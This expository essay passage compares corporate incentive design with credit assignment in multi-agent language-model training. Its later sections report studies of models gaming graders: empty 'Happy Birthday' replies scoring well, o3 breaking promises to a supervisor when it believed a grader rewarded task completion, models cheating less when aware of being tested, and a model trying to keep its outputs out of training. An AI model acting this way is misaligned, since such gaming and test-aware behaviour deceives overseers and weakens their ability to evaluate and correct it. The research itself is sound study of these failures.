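The comparison with free-riding is loose, since a subagent usually saves nothing by contributing less. It may never learn to contribute, because it receives the team's reward whether or not it does.

The "Happy Birthday" replies have no close counterpart in organizations because a human supervisor would notice at once that the work was missing. The process reward model had learned to grade the steps of attempted solutions, but not to recognize when a reply contained no solution. An automated judge can therefore make errors that would be obvious to a person, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

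None of the failures in the table resembles Heinz's practice of moving profit between years. The trainers in these experiments score each attempt separately, so a model can't save a success from one attempt to use in another. The table also has no price distortions like ADM's, because these agents don't trade with each other. When learning programs do trade, prices can become distorted, as in the bidding bubbles that Chang and colleagues found.

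## Whether dividing the reward beats sharing it

Dividing a reward gives units a measure to distort, but sharing it lets people free-ride and gives models a noisy signal that they learn from slowly. Few studies compare the two directly. Most of the evidence from companies shows only which method headquarters chose, while the evidence on results comes from a garment plant, a laboratory experiment and recent AI training.

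### What companies choose when units depend on each other

Suppose a division manager can redesign a component in a way that adds 4 to the division's own profit and 6 to the profits of the divisions that use it. A bonus based on the division's profit counts only 4 of the 10, while one based on company profit counts all 10 but also varies with every other division's luck. The more the divisions affect each other, the more of a manager's contribution a divisional bonus leaves out, so companies with interdependent divisions have more reason to base bonuses on company profit despite the extra noise.

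Bushman, Indjejikian and colleagues, in *Aggregate Performance Measures in Business Unit Manager Compensation* (1995), and Keating, in a 1997 study, were among the first to examine this choice with company data. They gave a second reason for using company profit: other units' actions make a division's profit a poorer guide to its own manager's work.

Later surveys support the idea only in part. *Decentralization, Interdependence and Performance Measurement System Design* (Abernethy, Bouwens and van Lent, 2001) surveyed the managers of 78 divisions of Dutch companies. Where a manager's decisions affected other divisions, companies put slightly less weight on the division's own profit or ROI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Where other divisions affected the manager's results, companies put more weight on the division's own figures, the opposite of what the researchers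 expected.

Bouwens, Hofmann and van Lent (2017), in *Performance Measures and Intra-Firm Spillovers*, found a clearer pattern by looking at effects between units in both directions together. They surveyed 122 managers about three kinds of measure: company-wide results, the unit's own results, and specific activities such as project milestones or quality. Earlier work, including a 2007 study by Bouwens and van Lent, had suggested that specific measures could also help with effects between units, but left unclear whether they replaced company-wide measures or worked alongside them.

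The survey points to the second answer. Bouwens and colleagues took the units most affected by other units and compared those that affected others least with those that affected others most. The units that affected others most had about 50 percentage points more weight on company-wide measures, about 17 points more on specific measures, and correspondingly less on their own results. Companies in this position therefore share the main result and also measure particular activities.

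These surveys show what companies choose but not whether it works, because none of them compares the profits of companies that chose differently. The same managers also reported both how their units were connected and how headquarters judged them.

### Team pay at a garment plant

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying workers for their individual output to paying teams for their joint output. Productivity rose by 14% on average.

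Free riding should have lowered productivity at this plant. In the earlier example based on Holmström's theory, sharing output equally among ten workers cut each one's effort by 90%. The theory leaves out workers helping and pressuring each other, and here that seems to have mattered more than the weaker individual incentive.

The 14% improvement combines the effects of sharing pay and working in teams, because the plant introduced both. The improvement was greatest for the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined. Perhaps the workers with the most to gain from cooperating joined first. If so, a company that put everyone in teams at once might gain less.

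The new scheme still divided reward between teams, since each team's pay depended on its own output and not on the whole plant's. It redrew the units so that workers who could help each other were in the same one.

*Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* compared piece rates, equal sharing and winner-take-all pay in a laboratory experiment. Participants worked on independent tasks, which separated the effect of pay from that of working together. Equal sharing raised the productivity of less able workers, possibly because they would have felt guilty about letting their partners down. But when participants could choose, they preferred piece rates to equal sharing. Because guilt is a human motive, this explanation gives no reason to expect a shared reward to have the same effect on a subagent.

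### Filtering the team's reward

AI developers also use both approaches. In Zhang's survey of agent teams, ten works give the team one shared reward and four give each agent its own. As with the company surveys, these counts show how often each approach was chosen, not how well it worked.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from LEAD-RL, a method Wu and colleagues developed for web research. The orchestrator can start up to 16 subagents. The only team reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer runs four attempts at each question and calculates the usual advantage for each.

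The orchestrator receives this team advantage unchanged. For the subagents, a separate language model judges each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. If *A* is the team advantage, the subagent receives

- max(*A*, 0) for a helpful report,
- *A* for a neutral report,
- min(*A*, 0) for a harmful report.

The team's advantage can't be passed to a helpful report if it is negative, or to a harmful report if it is positive. The judge sees the question, the correct answer, the subagent's instructions and report, and the evidence its tools returned, but not the team's final answer or whether that answer was right.

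Under the rubric, a report can be helpful without containing the answer, for instance by ruling out a plausible candidate with good evidence. A report that merely guesses the right answer is neutral, and so is one from a failed search that makes no misleading claim. The trainer also treats a report as neutral if the judge's stated confidence is below 0.8.

Suppose two of the four attempts at a question succeed, so the failed ones have an advantage of −1. In one failed attempt, three subagents report back, and the orchestrator accepts the wrong report. The trainer multiplies the gated advantages by a weight (0.4 early in training) and divides them by the number of subagents with nonzero gated advantages.

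| Subagent's report | Label | Team advantage | After the gate | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fact, with a source | Helpful | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unresolved list of candidates | Neutral | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Wrong candidate, stated confidently | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The orchestrator gets the full −1 for its part in the failure. With a shared reward, training would also have discouraged the first subagent's good work. If the same three reports had come from a successful attempt, the first two would each have received +0.2 and the harmful one would have received nothing.

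The gate rewards reports for pleasing the judge, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a filter on credit, not an added reward. Suppose the reports have no effect on the answer, and half of all attempts succeed. Over many attempts, reports judged neutral average an advantage of zero before weighting. Those judged helpful average +0.5, because the gate removes their losses, and those judged harmful average −0.5. Training therefore pushes subagents towards whatever the judge rates as helpful, even when the judge is wrong.

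### What the gate achieved

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of training on BrowseComp. All three used the same training data and started from the same model, which had already been trained on examples of good runs. Critical-path steps count only the slowest subagent at each stage, as in Moonshot's limit on run length.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical-path steps |
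|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.50% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.39% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Everyone, with shared credit | 71.00% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Everyone, with gated credit | 73.49% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Both simpler schemes made the model less accurate than it was at the start. Freezing the subagents, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, lowered accuracy the most. With shared credit, helpful reports became rarer and harmful ones more common, as one would expect if training rewards misleading reports in successful runs and penalizes good ones in failed runs.

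Gated credit did best on every measure, but its accuracy gains are small. BrowseComp has about 1,270 questions, so a score near 72% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The 1-point gain over the starting model could easily be chance. The 2.5-point lead over shared credit is better evidence of a real difference, but one run of each method isn't enough to confirm it.

The reduction in steps is more convincing. The critical path was 24.5% shorter with gated credit than with shared credit, even though neither method rewarded shorter runs. The runs lasted for different numbers of updates, 34 with shared credit and 60 with gated credit, but the gap was already there after 30 updates, when accuracy on the training questions was about 55% with both methods. At that point, the critical path averaged 226 steps with shared credit and 132 with gated credit. More reliable reports may have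 left the orchestrator with fewer errors to check, though Wu and colleagues didn't measure this.

The judge also had access to the correct answer, which few headquarters have. Both methods used that answer to score the team, but only gated credit used it to assess each report. The experiment therefore compares a shared reward with a divided reward that draws on more information. It doesn't show that dividing the reward would have helped if both methods had used the same information.

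### Faults in the training calculation

Some failures that look like problems with sharing come from errors in how trainers turn a reward into an advantage. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent before an answer agent replies. The usual method compares each agent's reward with the average reward over all attempts, including those in which that agent did nothing.

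For example, suppose three of four attempts succeed. The verifier calls the search agent in only two of the four attempts, one that succeeds and one that fails.

| Baseline for the search agent | Advantage in the success | Advantage in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| All four attempts | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Only the two attempts in which it acted | +1 | −1 |

With the common baseline, training on balance discourages the search agent's work, perhaps only because the verifier calls that agent when a question looks hard. The updates are also larger, with an average squared advantage of 1.67, compared with 1 under the agent's own baseline. Feng and colleagues prove that this mismatch between baselines can make updates grow without limit and destabilize training.

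Their remedy gives each agent its own baseline, while every agent still receives the same reward. In one search test, each role had its own 7-billion-parameter model. The team with a common baseline learned to stop calling the search agent, and its accuracy averaged 28.0% across seven sets of questions. With separate baselines, the average was 43.8%, slightly above the 42.1% of a single trained agent. The gain was much smaller in the other three search tests, at about 1 to 2.5 points.

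Another fault can produce "lazy agents", which contribute almost nothing to a team. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined a pair of agents in which one plans the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carries it out. The existing method gave every turn the same final advantage. During training, the second agent increasingly returned blanks or copied the plan. The researchers measured its influence by hiding one message at a time from the model and checking how much the next message changed. That influence fell almost to zero.

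Zhang and colleagues trace this laziness partly to a step that divides each turn's update by the number of turns. If two attempts each succeed with an advantage of +1, each turn counts for 0.5 in a two-turn attempt but only 0.2 in a five-turn one. Training therefore favours short successful conversations, and a blank reply keeps a conversation short. They argue that the same bias protects short attempts that fail. But by the same arithmetic, training discourages each turn of a short failure more strongly than each turn of a long one, so the bias should cause laziness mainly on problems that the pair usually solves.

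Their own method removes the division, adds credit for messages that influence the next one, and rewards the second agent for discarding its earlier work when that helps. The table shows averages over the four mathematics tests on which they also tried removing one part of the method at a time.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two agents, same credit for every turn | 41.0 |
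| Single agent | 46.2 |
| Two agents, full new method | 50.0 |
| New method without credit for influence | 43.6 |
| New method with the division by turns restored | 45.0 |
| New method without the reward for restarting | 47.2 |

Here, without credit for influence, the pair did worse than a single agent even after the calculation was corrected. This is the better evidence for dividing credit, although two of the tests have only 30 and 40 problems. Rewarding influence is also risky, because a persuasive mistake can change the next message as much as a good idea can.

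A divided reward might also help just by treating agents differently, even if the differences are inaccurate. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) includes a check on this. Three agents bid for the right to act, and their bids also determine their credit. With learned bids, the team earned an average reward of about 42 on the Iron Pickaxe task. When the researchers used random numbers for credit but kept the bidding for turns, the team earned 31. When the agents took turns and learned from the reward without bidding, it earned 15. Accurate credit helped, but letting the agents compete for turns seems to have helped more.

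### Whether the work should be divided at all

Assigning credit to subagents more accurately can improve the joint result only as much as the subagents can. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could delegate to as many as 20 subagents. Both had to build whole programs, and the main comparison used 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks.

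With subagents, the programs passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. When Lyu and colleagues held cost equal, a single agent did as well as one with subagents, or better.

The gain was larger on hard tasks, but much of it came from extra checking. On one task, rebuilding a database tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. It passed 75% alone when its instructions told it to study the original program's behaviour first. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points. Dividing credit among the subagents in this case would address a problem that a better instruction or a newer model had mostly removed.

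These agents had no special training for the experiment, and training can make delegation more useful. Wu and colleagues started from Ling-3-Flash, which scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents on BrowseComp. After all its training, the model scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents. The version trained only on example runs had already scored 72.5% with subagents, so showing the model how to delegate accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and dividing credit added at most one point.

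Web research also suits delegation better than programming does. Subagents can check five candidate answers separately, whereas the parts of a program have to work together.

### When to divide and when to share

Companies with closely connected units tend to rely more on shared results, but in *COSAC* (2026), individual credit was most clearly useful when AI agents depended on each other. Four small models answered science questions in turn, and the trainer varied how much of the reward depended on their agreeing on the right answer. When the entire reward depended on this agreement, individual credit led to a final team reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for shared-reward training. The test used only ten questions, and each figure had an uncertainty of about 0.04.

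The two findings are about different ways of dividing reward. A division's profit leaves out what it does for other divisions, so it becomes a worse reward as interdependence grows. Methods like the one in *COSAC* estimate each agent's contribution to the team's reward, so its effects on other agents still count. Strong interdependence is therefore a reason to avoid rewarding units only for their own results, but not a reason to give them all the same credit. A company that can't estimate each unit's effect on the whole does better to share the reward among units that affect each other, as the garment plant did within its teams.

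Longer runs strengthen the case for dividing credit, because they dilute a shared reward. Zhang considers a single advantage crude but workable for shorter attempts, and the experiments broadly fit this. Feng and colleagues' search team had at most four turns, and a shared reward worked well once each agent had its own baseline. Wu and colleagues' runs had critical paths of hundreds of steps, and shared credit made the model less accurate. The lazy agents are a partial exception, because credit for influence helped them in fairly short conversations. The studies also differ in models and tasks, and none varied length alone.

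How well a divided reward works depends on the judgement used to divide it. *DRACO* (2026) tested credit for individual steps with two kinds of rubric. Step credit lowered task completion by 3.7 points when the judge used one fixed rubric for everything, and raised it by 1.4 points when the judge used a rubric written for the particular attempt. An inaccurate judge can therefore lower completion by more than a good one raises it, which supports Wu and colleagues' choice to leave doubtful reports with the team's advantage.

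Judges also cost money. In *DRACO*, using a leading model as the judge for 100 training steps cost $1,607. Having the model in training grade its own attempts cut this to $316 and worked slightly better on one benchmark than training on real test results. A good rubric may matter more than a powerful judge. Chen and colleagues' method needs no judge for individual messages when a trainer can restore a run exactly.

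For short runs, or where no reliable judge exists, the evidence favours a shared reward with a separate baseline for each agent. For long runs with known answers and reports that a judge can check, it favours filtering the shared reward as Wu and colleagues do. Company headquarters rarely have known answers to check against, so their best equivalent is to pay closely connected units mainly on their joint result and partly on measures of specific activities that supervisors can check.

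## Which company lessons hold for trained components

Applying a lesson from companies to AI training, or the reverse, assumes that divisions and trained components respond to rewards in similar ways. The comparison works best for errors that come from how the reward is calculated, and less well for errors that depend on what the unit knows, fears or plans.

### The case for the comparison

Alignment, as defined at the start, depends only on how a unit's actions change its local reward and the joint result, not on the unit's motives. The manager of Horizon Petroleum's refinery may have wanted a bonus, while Dietterich's robot had no ambitions. Yet the refinery bought the wrong oil and the robot took the wrong door because both local measures left out a loss that fell elsewhere.

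The comparison also has support from the theory of contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, liken an AI system's reward to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long thought such contracts impossible in most cases, and their reasons have close parallels in AI:

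| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps |
|---|---|
| People can't think of every circumstance | Developers can't either, so systems have side effects that nobody foresaw |
| Writing more terms takes time and money | So does designing a more detailed reward |
| Courts can't verify some terms | Developers don't know how to train a system on some goals |
| Both sides expect to renegotiate when they know more | Developers expect to revise the reward |

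Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. If so, economists' advice on handling incomplete contracts is useful to developers. Holmstrom and Milgrom, for example, warn about rewarding only the measurable part of a job. In a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward but making room for other drivers is hard to reward, so the developer may get better results by rewarding speed less strongly than they could.

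Another is to "sell the firm" to the agent. A manager who buys a project for a fixed price keeps everything it earns, and so has a strong reason to run it well. The AI equivalent is to reward a component for the wider results its task contributes to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a social network's photo-tagging system might also be rewarded for the network's size or advertising revenue. This is the joint-result view again, and it has the same difficulty, because one badly tagged photograph hardly changes a year's advertising revenue.

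*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economics of delegation to language models that delegate to each other. The orchestrator is the principal, and the subagent is an agent that may have information or goals the principal doesn't share. The paper argues that economists had already defined much of what AI researchers now call scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

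### The case against it

Some people who accept the resemblance don't think the economic results carry over. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that one prominent account of AI catastrophe didn't fit the large literature on agency failures. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, replied that this literature can't settle the matter. Its models describe specific relationships, and a small change in the assumptions can change the best contract. Nearly all assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

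Their point about unknown actions applies to ordinary training too, although they were writing about catastrophic risks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the company knows what the tasks are, even though it can't measure all of them. But when Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, probably no one would have listed "Happy Birthday" as a possible solution. Economic theory is much more useful for estimating the damage from a known gap in a reward than for finding the gaps.

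A further objection is that trained components change their behaviour differently from managers. A manager can read a new bonus plan, work out how to exploit it and start the same day. Training makes outputs more likely after they have scored well, so it does not reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. It can, however, strongly reinforce a rare exploit once it appears. Suppose a model tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and the trainer compares eight attempts at each question. Fewer than 1% of these groups contain the exploit. But if it earns 1 when the other seven attempts earn 0, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1 for a right answer when half the attempts succeed.

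Because of this difference, company lessons about schemes that need planning and agreement, such as ADM's rebates, apply less well to trained components. The lesson that small flaws in a measure matter applies more strongly, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behavior that exploits a tiny flaw a manager might overlook or feel ashamed to use.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that machines don't bargain with their designers over rewards as people bargain over contracts. But they argue that a conflict of interest still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want. They call systems with this conflict "weakly strategic" and systems that might resist changes to their rewards or manipulate people "strongly strategic".

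### Rerunning, risk and trust

Developers can repeat a run with one unit changed, which a company's headquarters can't do with a financial year. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* with a team in which a generator answers mathematics problems and an evaluator decides whether to send each answer back. They replaced the trained evaluator with a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished answer. With the two larger of three model sizes, the team did about as well as before, so a one-line rule could do most of what the evaluator contributed at those sizes.

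Developers can rerun an AI system with one component changed to see how much that component affects the result, which a company could hardly do with a manager. They therefore need reported figures and supervisors' judgement less, though reruns still don't make the components' contributions add up to the overall result.

People also need compensation for risk. Suppose a manager's result equals effort plus luck, an effort of *e* is as unpleasant as losing *e*²/2 in pay, and the manager receives a share *b* of the result. The manager chooses an effort of *b*. If *r* measures how much the manager dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of luck, the company must add about *rb*²σ²/2 to pay. What remains for the two of them is

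*b* − *b*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2

which is highest when *b* = 1/(1 + *r*σ²). If *r*σ² is 3, the best share is only a quarter. A component needs no compensation for an unlucky score, so *r* is zero and the best share is 1. Developers therefore have no reason to soften a reward just because it is noisy, although noise still means that they need more runs. Nor do they have to divide a fixed sum, since giving every component the whole joint reward costs nothing.

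Trust also matters less for trained components than it does in companies, where bonuses based on judgement depend on it. Carlier and Davidson note that most economic models assume enforceable contracts, which people might not be able to impose on very powerful AI systems. But in ordinary training, software applies each update automatically, so the reward changes a component without any need for trust.

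### What a contract leaves unsaid

A company can leave much out of a contract because employees fill in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling guilty. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

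Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage depends on people having other reasons to work well, because the wage itself gives them none. In training, a component given a fixed reward learns nothing from it and keeps behaving as it did before.

Those habits may be useless for a robot trained from nothing, but a language model starts with some knowledge of how people behave. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* argues that models become human-like partly because they first learn to predict human writing, including realistic conversations and stories about people. A model that has learned how people treat vases may not need a separate penalty for breaking them. However, this theory of where human-like behaviour comes from doesn't show that such habits will survive strong rewards for something else.

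### When several units share the same weights

Rewarding one agent in an AI team can change how another behaves, whereas a bonus for one manager doesn't rewrite another manager's habits. This is because, as Feng and colleagues explain, agents may use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their instructions. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a system for training such teams, can calculate a separate reward for each role, but if the roles share a model, training on their experience still updates that one model.

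In one of the teams Zeng and colleagues tested, three voters answered a mathematics problem and an aggregator chose or combined their answers. Every role received the same reward for the final answer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the team's accuracy rose from 31.2% before training to 46.5% when all the roles shared one set of trainable weights, and to 50.9% when voters and aggregator had separate sets.

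The difference arose partly because the trainer averaged the updates from each output over that output's tokens. Suppose a voter writes 4,000 tokens and the aggregator writes 200. If each token's contribution were independent noise, the average over 200 tokens would typically be √20, or about 4.5, times as large as the average over 4,000. The aggregator would then have more influence over the weights that both roles use. Zeng and colleagues found that the deciding role accounted for well over its proportionate share of the update on mathematics problems. When they adjusted the calculation for length, the shared model learned almost as fast as the separate models and reached a similar peak.

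With separate weights, accuracy in several of the larger teams peaked and then fell. Each result comes from a single training run. Separate models also need more memory and computation, according to *UnityMAS-O*. Another option is to freeze the subagents, as Moonshot did. Zhang notes that Puppeteer, a 2025 system trained this way, can't improve beyond what its existing subagents allow.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

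OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest public example of a reward spreading beyond its target, in which the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and other small creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

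ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

OpenAI then used its programming agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with those words, which nobody had intended. This bias explained the habit under the Nerdy setting, but not why other users were also seeing goblins.

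OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. For example, if mentions went from 1% to 5% of responses with the instructions, they might go from 0.02% to 0.1% of responses without them. The second rate is still low, but it applies to far more responses.

Reusing the model's own outputs as training examples can then keep the habit going. Developers often use outputs from reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If 1% of outputs mention goblins, and the reward makes developers twice as likely to keep those outputs, about 2% of the examples will mention goblins, and a model that imitates them will mention goblins at that rate. A second round raises the rate to about 4%. If the developers then remove the reward but keep reusing outputs,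 the rate stays near 4%, because the examples already mention goblins that often.

OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and it removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

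This is good evidence that the reward spread, though OpenAI didn't report training an otherwise identical model without that reward. The case involves one model with two sets of instructions, but an orchestrator and subagents with shared weights work the same way, so a reward for one could plausibly change the other. ADM's pay plan showed how Nutrition's growth affected people in other segments, whereas no document could have shown OpenAI that a reward for Nerdy responses would change the rest of ChatGPT.

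The spread of habits from one role to another can also be useful. OpenAI reports in separate work that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits broadly improved alignment. A developer who finds a good habit in one role may get it in the others without separate training.

### Models that reason about their graders

The difference between a manager who plans and a component that training merely selects is also shrinking. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defends a selection-based account of AI motives but acknowledges that the account leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation.

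Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied such deliberation in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will later check a program.

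On alignment tests, the model wrote that it might be in such a test in 20.6% of attempts, up from 2%. OpenAI hadn't trained it on tests of this kind. Metagaming more broadly also rose on both alignment and ability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

The model's reasoning also depended on the stated consequences of its score. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told it that scoring *above* a threshold would block its release, and over training it wrote more and more about being evaluated. There was no such increase when they told it that scoring *below* the threshold would block release.

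None of this shows that metagaming made the model behave worse. In the survey test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe most fully, misaligned actions fluctuated during this training with no significant net change. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare. Metagaming was also rare in ordinary use, confirmed in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations.

The measure also counts only what a model writes down. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% before the later stages of training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about its graders.

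A later study by the same two organizations, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), does not rely on written reasoning. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

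| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken more promises in the second case. The late version instead did what it believed the grader would reward, much as a manager follows the bonus plan rather than the chief executive's speeches. This is strong evidence that the model's beliefs about rewards affected its behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues created those beliefs artificially, in versions of o3 without safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

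Newer models show signs of similar behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick test of one task very tentative.

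OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked developers to exclude its output from training. These actions may be harmless or even helpful, but they involve looking beyond the current score, as Heinz's managers did when they prepared for next year's target. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raised a more worrying possibility in 2018, that a system expecting a new reward might withhold information to keep the old one.

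### Which lessons carry over

| Company lesson | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A score that leaves out effects on other units leads to bad choices | Holds | The error comes from the calculation and needs no motive |
| Rewarding the measurable part of a job harms the rest | Holds | Training reinforces what the reward counts |
| Units exploit flaws in their measures | Holds | Training can reinforce an exploit that nobody planned |
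| Headquarters can't test what each unit contributed | Holds in part | Developers can often rerun a task, but contributions may not add up |
| Each unit can have its own reward | Holds in part | A reward for one role can change every role that shares its weights |
| Units plan around how headquarters will judge them | Holds in part | Some models act on beliefs about their graders, but the evidence comes mostly from artificial tests |
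| Sharing a result weakens each unit's incentive | Fails | Every component can receive the full reward, though the signal may be noisy |
| Noisy results call for weaker rewards | Fails | Components need no compensation for risk |
| Rewards based on judgement require trust | Fails | Training applies the reward whether or not the component expects it |
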